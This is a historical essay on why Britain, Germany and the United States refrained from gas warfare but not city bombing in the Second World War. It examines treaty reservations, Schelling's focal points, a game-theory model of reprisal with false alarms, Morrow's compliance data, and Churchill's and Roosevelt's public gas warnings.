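# Restraint from Gas Warfare and City Bombing under Threat of Reprisal in the Second World War

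## The weapons, the rules and the pledges of 1939

During the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States each manufactured tens of thousands of tons of poison gas, but none of them used it in battle against the others. Britain and Germany also began the war with a limit that allowed their aircraft to attack only military objectives, but it collapsed between 1940 and 1942. No court or police force enforced either limit. The restraint on gas is usually explained by each side's fear of retaliation, but Britain and Germany had the same kind of fear about city bombing, and it did not prevent the bombing. Historians of the war ask why one limit lasted and the other did not, as do people who have lately wondered whether rival AI systems might refrain from punishing each other for a similar reason.

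### Gas and the bomber

Large-scale gas warfare began near Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915, when German troops released a cloud of chlorine toward French lines. The German command wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches, and the Allies soon used gas too. Masks removed much of its effect until July 1917, when Germany introduced mustard gas, which was more dangerous and lingered where it fell. *Evaluation of Chemical Warfare Policy Alternatives* (Burt, Nerlich and colleagues, 1977), a study for the US Defense Department, shows that gas had become a regular weapon by the end of the war. In November 1917 General John Pershing, the American commander in France, wanted a tenth of his artillery shells to contain gas. The plan for January 1919, had the war continued, was a quarter.

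Gas injured far more men than it killed. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, puts gas casualties in the First World War at roughly 1.29 million, of whom about 93 percent survived, which implies about 90,000 deaths. About 12 percent were permanently disabled. Between the wars, some officers took such figures as proof that gas was the humane choice. After surviving an early gas attack at Ypres, Ernest Shepard, a British company sergeant major, wrote in his diary that his regiment would now take no prisoners.

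The parties to the Hague Declaration of 1899 had already agreed not to use projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gases, and the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907 also forbade poison and poisoned weapons. The declaration applied only in a war between its parties, and it lapsed if a state outside it joined the fighting. Germany argued that the declaration did not cover its chlorine attack because its troops had released the gas from canisters rather than projectiles. Each side later claimed that the other had used gas first and so had freed it from the rule.

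After 1918, fear of gas attacks shifted from the trenches to cities. Aircraft could now fly further with heavier loads, and in the early 1920s two advocates of air power, the Italian general Giulio Douhet and the American general William "Billy" Mitchell, urged air forces to adopt gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that the League of Nations' military advisers resolved in 1920 that gas was no crueller than certain other weapons when armies used it on combatants, but "barbarous and inexcusable" when they used it on anyone else. The advisers' president then conceded that nobody could confine a gas to a defined area. The next year Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, warned a committee of its Assembly that poison bombs dropped from aircraft might destroy civilian populations wholesale.

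A League of Nations committee consulted chemists and bacteriologists. It concluded in its 1924 report that nobody had solved the problem of protecting civilians, and that a country with a large chemical industry could prepare in secret and strike without warning. In the 1920s, then, people largely feared gas warfare and the bombing of cities as a single threat, though the law later treated them separately.

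### The law on gas

A first attempt at a new ban was an article against gas in a treaty that the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922. The treaty never took effect because France refused to ratify it over its clauses on submarines. Delegates at a League conference on the arms trade reused the article's wording in the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 and added bacteriological warfare to the ban. The Protocol came into force on 8 February 1928.

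The text fills barely a page and forbids only use in war. States could still develop, make and store gas, and nobody had authority to inspect them. Some governments preferred it that way. In 1932, a disarmament conference in Geneva considered banning preparation for gas warfare as well. In a cable quoted by Burt and colleagues, the US State Department told its delegates that such a promise would lead to suspicion, then evasion, then demands for international control, and would weaken the ban on use. The War Department refused to give up any existing plant or stockpile.

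The Protocol is also a contract. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders takes to mean that a state owed nothing to an enemy outside the Protocol and could answer a gas attack with gas. Many governments stated these limits in reservations, the formal conditions that a state attaches when it ratifies a treaty. Britain attached two, which appear in Hansard (1955), the official record of debates in Parliament. The Protocol bound Britain only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban. France and the Soviet Union made similar declarations, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center. Read literally, the clause about allies meant that a Japanese gas attack could have released Britain from its promise to Germany once Germany and Japan were allies in the same war.

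The reservations in effect made the Protocol a ban on first use, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, also concludes. First use means being the first side in a conflict to use a restricted weapon. Retaliation in kind means answering an attack with the same type of weapon or against the same type of target, such as gas for gas or a city for a city. The law of war defines a reprisal more narrowly, as an otherwise unlawful act that a belligerent commits in answer to an enemy's unlawful act, to make the enemy stop. If Germany had gassed British troops, Britain could have retaliated in kind without having to justify it as a reprisal under the Protocol, because Britain's reservation would already have ended the Protocol's ban between the two countries. Politicians in 1939 used "reprisal" more loosely, for almost any way of hitting back.

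The United States had no treaty obligation to refrain from using gas. Its delegation had proposed and signed the Protocol, but the Senate refused consent, and the country did not ratify it until 1975. Senators objected that nobody could enforce the ban and that the country should keep the right to defend itself with gas. The army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry had campaigned hard against ratification. Burt and colleagues find the defence objection unsound, since Britain and France ratified the Protocol and still kept the right to retaliate. They infer that the Senate wanted to keep even the option of using gas first.

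The historian Barton Bernstein writes in *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) that every peacetime president from Warren Harding to Franklin Roosevelt called gas immoral and pledged to abide by the Protocol. In 1934, however, a joint board of the army and navy authorised chemical warfare from the outset of any future war unless a ratified treaty forbade it, apparently without consulting the White House. The services had little means of carrying this out at the time, as the Chemical Warfare Service had about 500 army personnel and an average budget of $1.5 million a year.

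### Bombing without a treaty

No comparable treaty, even a conditional one, covered bombing. The Hague regulations of 1907 did forbid attacks on undefended towns by whatever means, but their drafters were thinking of attacks by armies on the ground, and a city with anti-aircraft guns and a garrison was hard to call undefended. At the Washington conference, a subcommittee on aircraft decided that states could neither prohibit military aeroplanes nor effectively limit their number, and the delegates left the rules of air war to a later conference. Jurists drafted rules at The Hague in 1923, but no treaty resulted. Part of the difficulty was that governments could give up gas and lose only one weapon, whereas a serious limit on bombing would have interfered with the main purpose of an air force. Lawyers had also not settled whether civilians had "any inherent right of immunity" from attack,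 a question that the interwar legal study *Aerial Bombardment* still set out to answer.

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt asked the governments in London, Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw to declare publicly that their forces would under no circumstances bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air. Each pledge would depend on all opponents keeping the same rule. The text of his appeal is in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (1939). The replies also combined an absolute pledge with a condition.

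France replied that evening. In *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, Bullitt (1939) reported from Paris that French commanders already had orders to limit bombing to strictly military objectives, and that France would of course act as it saw fit if the enemy did otherwise. Britain replied in similar terms, and the two governments then issued a joint declaration, which Lord Mottistone read out in the House of Lords on 13 September (Hansard, 1939). The declaration said that their orders prohibited bombardment by air, sea or land artillery of anything except "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". The two governments also reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and said that they would ask Germany for the same assurance. If the enemy failed to observe any of these restrictions, they reserved the right to act as they considered appropriate.

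That last clause was loose. Nothing in it matched the answer to the offence, so a German breach over bombing would, on the wording of the declaration alone, have freed the Allies over gas as well. (They would still have had the Protocol to observe.)

Germany answered separately on bombing and gas, and Hansard reports that the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, read both answers to the Lords. On bombing, Hitler told Roosevelt that he endorsed the appeal "unconditionally" and that the German air force had orders to restrict itself to military objectives. He added the condition that opposing air forces keep to the same rule. On gas, the British ambassador in Berlin had left a note of inquiry when he asked for his passports. Germany replied through the Swiss Minister in London, on 8 September according to Hansard (1941), that it would observe the Protocol for the duration of the war but reserved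 "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed it.

The bombing pledge was in doubt from the first day. A British minister later told the Commons that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September (Hansard, 1943). By the middle of the month the German High Command had announced that it would break resistance in Polish towns with all the means at its disposal, and it blamed the Poles for turning the towns into battlefields. *The Chargé in Germany (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (Kirk, 1939) relayed the announcement to Washington. In the Lords, the Labour peer Lord Strabolgi asked whether Hitler's promise covered Poland or only the war with Britain, and Halifax replied that he could find no geographical limit in its wording. Britain had stated its right to respond but chose not to use it for the time being, and its aircraft over Germany went on dropping leaflets.

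Strabolgi had identified an ambiguity about whom the pledge protected, but the ambiguity about what it forbade was worse. A threshold is a line whose crossing both sides would recognise as the end of restraint. For gas, any use crossed the line. Some weapons were harder to classify, and in 1944 British chiefs worried that white phosphorus, which was lawful as smoke, might count as a forbidden weapon if used against troops. But an enemy could not mistake a cloud of mustard gas for anything else. The threshold for bombing was less clear because it depended on what counted as a military objective and on how many civilians might die around it.

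In the House of Lords debate of 13 September, Mottistone passed on a colleague's warning that bombing was a slippery slope, which would start with a little factory in a little town and lead to a larger town, then a city, and at last the capitals. Strabolgi could think of only one military target in Germany that bombers could hit without killing civilians, the fortified upper part of the island of Heligoland. If he was even roughly right, a rule against killing any civilians would have prevented almost all bombing of Germany, and any weaker rule would have left each side to judge how much harm to civilians was too much. Halifax admitted in the same debate that modern war had made it vastly more difficult to tell combatants from non-combatants.

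### The stocks and the outcome

The governments that had promised not to be the first to use gas went on to make a great deal of it. Bernstein's totals as of mid-1945, published in American Heritage, are below.

| Country | Chemical agents produced (tons, approximate) |
|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 |
| Germany | 70,000 |
| Britain | 40,000 |
| Japan | 7,500 |

These figures measure production, not the stocks in depots on any given date, and they leave out the Soviet Union and Italy. The totals also depend on the unit and on whether the compiler counts bulk agent alone or includes filled shells and bombs. Bernstein does not specify short or metric tons, and that choice alone changes the American figure by more than 12,000 tons. No plausible correction changes the ranking of the United States and Japan, since American output was about eighteen times the Japanese. The table also does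 not show how late the American lead came. The Chemical Warfare Service received a billion dollars in 1942, several hundred times its annual budget in the mid-1930s, so Roosevelt had little gas to retaliate with in the first years of the war.

The limits on warfare lasted for different lengths of time, and that difference needs explaining. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro points out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) that states between the wars had singled out three methods as illegitimate: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and gas. All three were militarily significant, and when the war began governments wanted to limit each. The limit on submarine attacks broke down almost at once. The limit on bombing held for some months, then governments turned to raids on whole cities. Britain and Germany had both expected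 and prepared for gas warfare, but neither used gas against the other during the war.

The restraint on gas had exceptions. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia before the war and Japan used it in China, both against opponents with little means of retaliating. Germany murdered Jews with gas in its camps, where there was no armed enemy to retaliate. Among powers that could retaliate, though, the limit on gas lasted through six years of a war in which they gave up most other limits. The pledges of 1939 do not explain why restraint on gas lasted and restraint on bombing did not. Britain, France and Germany promised both within the same fortnight, in much the same terms, and on condition that the enemy did the same.

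## How fear of reprisal can hold a limit in place

The governments that promised restraint in September 1939 could have broken their promises at any time, and only the enemy could have made them regret it. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains by it. Two enemies who deter each other from the same act practice tacit restraint, in which both keep a limit without a binding agreement, each on condition that the other does too. They need to have the same limit in mind, although they can hardly discuss it, and each has to continue to find it worth keeping.

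### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate might still settle on a limit. He began with puzzles in which people had to coordinate without talking. In one, two parachutists land in different places with the same map and have to find each other. On the map most like the one Schelling printed, seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. Another map had a single house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house and all met, while four each chose a different crossroads and met nobody.

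Schelling admitted that his sample was unscientific, but the house and the crossroads illustrate his point well. People converge on an option that stands out and has no similar alternatives, which he called a focal point. They often accept it even when it suits the other party better, because if they hold out for something fairer, they fail to coordinate at all.

Schelling thought limits in war worked in the same way. Belligerents could have tried a rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and he conceded that many might have been more impartial in their effect on the war. But under any version of "some gas", each side would have had to guess how much the other would allow, where and in what circumstances. "No gas" avoids this guessing and gives an army a place to stop, much as a river does for retreating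 troops. If they fall back beyond the river, the enemy has no reason to expect them to stand at one field rather than the next.

The First World War offers a partial test of Schelling's argument, since the Hague Declaration had banned only gas projectiles. The political scientist James Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, notes that Britain and France, like Germany, began by releasing gas from cylinders, and he dates the first breach of the ban on gas shells to a French attack in February 1916. On his dating, the partial ban held for about ten months among armies that were already gassing each other. That is longer than Schelling's argument would lead one to expect, though the ban did little to protect soldiers in the trenches.

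Another reason to respect a simple rule, according to Schelling, is that once the two sides break it, they may not find a new one in time to stop the war from widening. Retaliation in kind, such as answering a gas attack with gas, at least gives the enemy some idea of where it will end. If the victim replies with a different weapon or in a different place, the enemy has to work out the new limits while under attack.

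The argument so far concerns where a limit is likely to settle, and much less whether it will hold. Schelling acknowledged this when he said that the bare facts that gas stayed out of the Second World War and that the Korean War remained limited were more persuasive than his analysis. Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because "no bombing" would have been as simple as "no gas", yet no major air force wanted it. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, a blog post, quotes Schelling calling the understanding about gas "voluntary and reciprocal". On Schelling's account, the Geneva Protocol supplied an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose to. Their choice depended on what each stood to gain and lose.

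### What restraint has to be worth

Game theory has a simple way to write this down. Suppose that two enemies each decide, every month, whether to use gas. For either side a month can go in four ways:

- T is the value of using gas while the enemy does not.
- R is the value of a month in which neither uses it.
- P is the value of a month in which both use it.
- S is the value of suffering a gas attack without replying.

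If T > R > P > S, a side does better in any single month by using gas, whatever the enemy does, because T is more than R and P is more than S. If the war lasted only one month, both sides would use gas and get P, although both would prefer R, a situation known as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A longer war changes the calculation because the enemy can reply. Under the harshest rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, each side refrains until the other uses gas, and then both use it for the rest of the war. The weight that a side gives to next month compared with this one, d, combines its patience with the chance that the war will still be going on. A government that cares equally about both months and sees a 90 percent chance of the war continuing has a d of 0.9.

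If a side keeps to the limit, its total is

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

If it attacks now, it gets T once and P ever after:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

Restraint pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so restraint is at least as good as attacking when d is at least 0.5. A surprise attack gains the attacker 2 this month and loses it 2 in every later month, so it brings no net gain if the attacker expects the war to last at least one more month after this one. The numbers are invented and only their relative sizes matter, but they show how much a long war favors restraint. A side that expects 20 more months of fighting, counting the present one, has a d of 0.95 if it does not discount the future. With R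 and P unchanged, T would have to exceed 41 before that side did better by attacking.

S drops out of the formula, but it must be lower than P for the threat to be believable. That is, a country that has suffered a gas attack must be better off retaliating than putting up with more attacks.

The same payoffs can also lead to a gas war. If each side expects the other to use gas, each does best by using it too. So fear of reprisal does not produce restraint by itself. Each side must also expect the other to hold back, and a focal point or a public pledge can help create that expectation. Morrow calls this shared expectation a "common conjecture". He argues that governments contribute to it when they ratify a treaty, because they are publicly telling a future enemy which rules they mean to keep.

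### False alarms and forgiveness

The argument so far assumes that each side always knows what the other has done, which is unlikely to hold in war. Misattribution means blaming an event on the wrong actor, or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. A shell that hits a chemical store could look like a gas attack, and a garbled report from the front could give the same false impression.

Suppose that in each month there is a probability e of an incident that sets off the grim trigger by mistake, so that both sides use gas from the following month. Write V for the value of restraint and W for the value of a permanent gas war. Then

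V = R + d[(1 − e)V + eW] and W = P + dW.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives V − W = (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − e)). A deliberate attack is worth T + dW, which is T − P more than W. Restraint therefore pays when (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − e)) is at least T − P, which simplifies to

d(1 − e) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent a month, the d needed in the example rises only from 0.5 to about 0.53, so neither side has much more reason to attack than before. But the limit survives the 68 months of the European war only if no month brings a false alarm, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 68, or about 3 percent. The chance of survival falls below 50 percent after 14 months. Even at a rate of 1 percent a month, the limit would have only about a 50 percent chance of lasting the whole war.

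Both sides can therefore have good reason to keep a limit that will almost certainly break. If fear of reprisal did keep gas out of the European war, either false alarms were very rare or governments were slower to retaliate than the grim trigger strategy requires.

Under a more forgiving rule, a side would use gas for a fixed number of months and then return to restraint. The table keeps the same payoffs and 5 percent false alarm rate.

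| Length of the gas war after an alarm | Smallest d at which restraint pays | Expected months of restraint out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.67 | 62 |
| 3 months | 0.58 | 59 |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 44 |
| Rest of the war | 0.53 | 19 |

Forgiveness allows many more months without gas, because a mistake no longer ends restraint permanently, but it also weakens deterrence. The threat of a permanent gas war would deter a side with a d of 0.6, but that side would attack if it expected the punishment to end after two months. A single month of punishment would deter nobody in this example, however patient, because the later loss is no bigger than the immediate gain and is less certain. With these numbers, a year of punishment looks like the best compromise, since it deters almost as well as a permanent gas war and more than doubles the months of restraint.

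In practice, the hard part would be ending the use of gas. Both armies would have to stop at about the same time, and each would have to believe that the other had stopped, after both had spent a year training and supplying their troops for gas warfare. Schelling's doubt about replacing broken rules applies fully here.

Governments could also wait for better evidence before retaliating, or let a single doubtful incident pass. This makes them less likely to retaliate over a false alarm, but an enemy who knows they do this can make small attacks and call them accidents.

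### What happened to other rules of war

Morrow tested the role of reciprocity on a much wider set of cases. The data, which Morrow and Jo (2006) described in an earlier article, cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Each entry records how one country treated one enemy on one of nine subjects, among them prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. For example, French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and German treatment of French prisoners are separate entries. The researchers scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the scores into four levels of compliance.

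Of 947 entries with usable evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance and 21 percent low compliance. In the remaining 6 percent, the country had in effect ignored the rule. Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. Morrow matched the two sides on 1,066 entries, counting every pair once from each direction. In 580 of these, the country had the same level of compliance as its enemy, and in only 76 did the two differ by more than one level.

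The resemblance between the two sides' conduct is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks. The entries describe conduct over a whole war, so they do not show who did what first, and both armies may behave worse in a savage war without either retaliating. Morrow used statistical methods to separate each side's influence on the other, and the link remained. But he concedes that the data cannot show how often the threat of reprisal worked, because two sides that both obey a rule may have no wish to break it, a difficulty that also applies to gas.

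The dates of first violations are stronger evidence. Morrow estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would break it was over 40 percent on the following day, almost five in six within five days, and 95 percent within a month. The dates cannot prove that the second violation was meant as a reply, but its speed is hard to explain otherwise. If the second violations were replies, the threat of reprisal was real, though five days is not long to find out whether the first violation was an accident.

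Of the eight subjects Morrow compared, leaving out declarations of war, gas had the best record of compliance, aerial bombing came fourth, and the treatment of civilians had the worst. He attributes this order to how easily individuals can break the rules on each subject. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner, and the enemy may not know whether he acted on orders, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders have issued it. The false-alarm rate for gas in the model ought therefore to be low, because the enemy can be fairly sure that commanders ordered a gas attack.

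The explanation is plausible, but Morrow and Jo's coding exaggerates restraint in the use of gas. They recorded full compliance whenever specialist histories mentioned no use of chemical or biological weapons, even for countries that had none, reasoning that such countries could have made them. For bombing, they left out countries without an air force. The excellent record on gas therefore partly reflects armies that had no gas to use.

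Treaties seemed to matter most when both enemies had ratified them. Each side then responded 28 to 162 percent more strongly to the other's conduct, depending on the comparison. On subjects where individuals had little scope to act alone, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of cases if both had ratified the treaty and in 37 percent if neither had. Part of that gap may come from the subjects themselves, because no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force, so every bombing case is in the unratified group. Compliance was worst where only one side had ratified. However, the limit on gas held between Germany and the United States even though only Germany had ratified the Geneva Protocol.

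Morrow's results give mixed support to Schelling's preference for clear lines. Countries reacted more strongly to clear breaches than to disputed ones when no treaty bound both sides, but clarity made no difference when a treaty did bind both. The sample included few disputed violations. Only ten occurred under treaties that both sides had ratified, all in cases where both complied well.

The idea that retaliation stays within one kind of warfare has better support. Morrow looked for signs that countries answered violations on one subject with violations on another. Of 28 possible links between subjects, five passed a loose statistical test, about as many as chance alone would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. The Anglo-French declaration of 1939 had left the Allies free to answer bombing with gas, but if Britain and Germany followed the usual pattern, abandoning restraint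 in bombing cities need not have led them to use gas.

In *Gaming the Laws of War*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton reviewed the book that grew out of this work. He called it the most comprehensive empirical study of the subject but found the tests hard to follow, partly because the hypotheses in one chapter do not match the questions in the next. He also doubted how well findings from wars between states would apply to later conflicts, most of which are civil wars. That second concern matters less for the Second World War, which supplied many of Morrow's cases.

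### When the threat does not work

Fear of reprisal does not restrain an attacker whose victim cannot retaliate. The attacker then gets T every month instead of T once and P afterwards, so restraint is never the better choice, however patient the attacker is. A weak reply helps only a little. If the victim can do some damage, so that P is 2.5 instead of 1, the d required for restraint in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

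Morrow's cases fit this well. He identified seventeen in which a country committed serious violations early in a war, although this was unlikely according to his statistics. In at least eleven of them, he judged, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. Germany destroyed much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its invasion in 1941 and could then bomb Soviet cities with little fear of retaliation. Countries that could have retaliated in kind rarely chose not to. Morrow found only seven clear examples of a side that, for reasons other than weakness, kept the rules while its enemy flouted them, and all seven concerned the treatment of the wounded.

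The threat also weakens as the expected end of a war approaches, because less time remains for punishment. A government that sees only a 30 percent chance of fighting on into next month has a d of at most 0.3, too low for restraint in the example. If both sides knew which month would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it. The threat of punishment in that month would then deter nobody in the month before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier month, back to the start of the war. In real wars, uncertainty about when the fighting will end prevents this.

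The evidence supports neither of two predictions about which side would break the limit. A common view is that the losing side will, out of desperation. Morrow's own model predicted that the side close to victory would, because it can use a violation to force a surrender and need not worry about retaliation afterwards. Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations began more than a year into a war. In five of them, neither side was clearly ahead. None of the violators was clearly winning, and only one, Serbia in the First World War, was clearly beaten. Serbia marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains with its own retreating army.

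Most rules that broke did so early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its initial level within a year. Morrow reads this as proof that countries seize an advantage as soon as they see one. The risk may also have fallen because the governments most inclined to break a rule do so at once, so those still complying are the more cautious ones. Either way, a limit that had survived its first year was more likely to last than a new one, though it was far from secure.

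Finally, a side may prefer a war in which both use the weapon to one in which neither does. It might expect to do better in a gas war because it has better masks and larger stocks, or its air force might believe that bombing cities will win the war whatever the enemy does in return. P is then greater than R, and if P is 4 in the example, the formula requires a d of at least 2, which is impossible. A threat to retaliate in kind would not deter such a government, because it would accept the retaliation. Some governments signal this preference in advance. Japan did not ratify the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, and Morrow considers this an early sign of how its army would treat the men it captured.

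If gas is so awkward to use that T is lower than R, a government will not use it even without any threat from the enemy. The model takes these preferences as given, whereas Legro traces them to military culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. Historians cannot tell just from a record of months without an attack whether two armies feared each other's gas or had no use for their own.

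## The public warnings of Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1942 and 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt threatened that Britain and the United States would use gas if an enemy gassed the Soviet Union or China. Threatening to retaliate for an attack on an ally or other third party is called extended deterrence, and such a threat is harder to believe than one made by the likely victim. In the game described earlier, a threat is believable if the victim would rather fight a gas war (P) than suffer gas attacks without replying (S). When the victim is an ally, the country making the threat suffers little from S, but retaliating would expose its own soldiers and cities to P, so the enemy may well doubt that it would retaliate.

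A threat of reprisal deters only if the enemy also expects to be spared if it holds back. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt's cabinet was arguing over whether the United States should offer that assurance.

### Hull's declaration and Stimson's silence

In January 1942 Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, wanted to commit the United States to the Geneva Protocol, which the Senate had never approved. Burt and colleagues describe his proposal as an offer to exchange pledges with Japan, on condition of reciprocity, as Britain, France, Germany and Italy had already done. Bernstein, in American Heritage, describes it as a unilateral declaration. Either way, the enemy would have learned that the United States did not intend to use gas first. The State Department had argued since the 1920s that the country was morally bound not to do so, because it had proposed and ratified the ban in the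 Washington treaty, even though that treaty never took effect. Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, agreed with Hull.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, opposed a public statement. He pointed out that Germany, Italy and Japan had repeatedly broken treaties, and that Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan in China. He also expected a statement to start a moral and political argument at home, which would delay gas production and make America look weak. He wrote that the only deterrent was fear of American retaliation, and that for the present the best policy was "to keep our mouths tight shut". According to Burt and colleagues, he knew that the country was unprepared for gas warfare.

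Stimson had a good reason not to draw attention to an empty arsenal, but silence could protect only the United States itself. Japan might assume that the United States would retaliate with gas if American troops were gassed, but it had no reason to assume the same for Chinese troops unless Washington said so. Stimson also objected that Japan had a record of breaking treaties, but that was a reason to distrust Japan's word and had no bearing on whether it would fear retaliation.

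### Churchill's promise to Stalin

In March 1942 the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, told Churchill there were signs that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. In a secret message that reached Stalin on 21 March, Churchill (1942) promised that Britain would treat a gas attack on Russia exactly as it would treat one on itself. He said he had consulted the chiefs of staff and had been building up an immense store of gas bombs to drop from aircraft.

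According to the Churchill Archives Centre's (1942) summary of his reply of 27 March, Stalin asked Churchill to make the promise public and to extend the warning to Finland, Germany's partner. He offered to issue a similar warning on Britain's behalf, and asked for chemical supplies for defence and counter-attack. On 9 April Churchill agreed to warn both Germany and Finland at the beginning of May, and offered mustard gas and bleaching materials (Churchill Archives Centre, 1942).

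Phillips (2022), in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence*, gives more weight to a German message that British codebreakers had deciphered. The message was ambiguous and not marked urgent, but it suggested that a gas attack might be in preparation, and Phillips says this was enough for Churchill to repeat his private commitment in public. If the message arrived shortly before the speech, it can hardly have been his main reason, since he had promised Stalin the warning a month earlier.

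Churchill broadcast the warning on 10 May 1942. He repeated Britain's 1939 promise not to use gas unless Germany did so first, but now extended the threat of retaliation to cover an ally. In *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War*, Churchill (1942) said that Britain would treat the unprovoked use of gas against Russia "exactly as if it were used against ourselves". If the government was satisfied that Hitler had used gas in this way, British aircraft would carry gas warfare "on the largest possible scale" against military objectives in Germany, though Churchill did not mention Finland.

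Britain had some means of doing this. In October 1940 the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) recorded a request to the Air Ministry for plans for instant retaliation if Germany gassed Britain. In February 1941 the committee reported that the navy saw no use for gas between ships at sea and could not recommend releasing clouds of it against the shore. With no British army on the Continent by 1942, only the air force could carry out a threat against Germany. Churchill spent much of the same broadcast describing how its raids were growing, and said that Britain could now drop many times the tonnage on Germany that Germany could drop on Britain. The boast made the gas threat more believable. It also reminded German listeners that Britain was already hitting their cities as hard as it could, so the phrase "military objectives" offered them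 little comfort. Phillips reads the warning as a threat to drop gas on German cities.

Churchill also needed the British public to accept the risk of German gas in return. He told them he was giving the warning publicly so that nobody would neglect precautions. Regional reports to the Ministry of Information found general approval of the warning and little nervousness, though few people seem to have gone back to carrying gas masks. According to a summary at the Churchill Archives Centre, John Tinker wrote to Churchill to recommend answering German gas with explosives rather than gas. That would have spared Britain a gas war, but the threat would have had little force in May 1942 because Britain was already dropping explosives on Germany.

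German radio was silent for 24 hours after Churchill's warning, then said that Germany would keep its 1939 pledge not to use gas unless the enemy did so first, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Gas Warfare* (1943). The reply shows that the warning had reached Berlin and that the German government wanted to be seen as bound by the pledge, but it is poor evidence that Churchill prevented an attack. Germany gave up nothing by repeating the pledge, and an ambiguous message and some Soviet reports do not establish that it had planned to break it.

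### Who would decide to retaliate

The British chiefs of staff worried that Churchill's promise could start a gas war over Soviet claims that nobody in London could verify. After a gas attack on British troops, British doctors could have examined the casualties and there would probably have been a shell or two to analyse, but after an attack near Kharkov the government might have had only Moscow's word. The Soviet Union also stood to gain if British gas raids forced Germany to keep more aircraft at home, so even an honest Soviet commander had little reason to be careful about what he reported. Churchill's phrase "if we are satisfied" left the judgement to Britain, but neither Hitler nor Stalin could tell from it what evidence would satisfy Churchill.

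On 5 June a reporter asked Roosevelt whether he had received reports of gas use in the European theatre. He said that he had, but that they were not yet authoritative, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Poison Gas in Europe* (1942). Neither Britain nor the United States retaliated, though under the grim trigger such a report could have begun a gas war.

The next British warning was more definite and promised faster retaliation. On 19 April 1943 Churchill told Stalin of a rumour from Spain that Germany was planning to use gas on the Soviet front, and asked whether he should repeat his declaration (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Stalin replied the same day that he had heard the rumour too and supported a new threat. In a statement printed by the Otago Daily Times, Downing Street cited reports from several sources and promised that any use of gas against the Russians by "the Nazis or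 their satellites" would immediately bring the fullest possible use of gas against German munition centres, ports and other military objectives.

Adding satellites closed the gap over Finland by exposing Germany to retaliation for what its partners did, which gave Berlin a reason to restrain them. "Immediately" was a riskier change, because the printed text has no condition like "if we are satisfied", and a government that promises to retaliate at once leaves itself little time to find out whether the attack took place. A Soviet embassy official told the *Daily Mail* that his government had passed on word of gas supplies reaching the German armies. Nobody outside the two governments could tell how many of the "several sources" were independent of one another.

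Under the CCS 106 series of papers on gas policy from the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint body of British and American commanders, neither country would use gas without the other's consent. The rule protected each from a gas war that the other might start by mistake, and it mattered most to Britain, whose cities, unlike American ones, were within reach of German bombers. It also weakened the threat, since either government could delay or block the retaliation that the other had promised in public. None of the warnings mentioned the rule. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* disputes the usual view that American retaliation would have been automatic, and argues that the country's gas policy reflected the alliance that controlled it.

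### Roosevelt's warning to Japan

Churchill's broadcast soon prompted a request from China. T. V. Soong, the Chinese foreign minister, brought a telegram from his government to Sumner Welles, the Under Secretary of State. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)* reproduces its text. According to the telegram, the Japanese had fired gas shells at Chienteh and Kinhwa in eastern Chekiang and dropped gas bombs at Chienteh. They had also used mustard gas at Ichang in October 1941, and Chinese and foreign doctors had examined the affected soldiers. China wanted a statement like Churchill's, "couched in sternest tones". Welles replied that only the President could decide such a matter.

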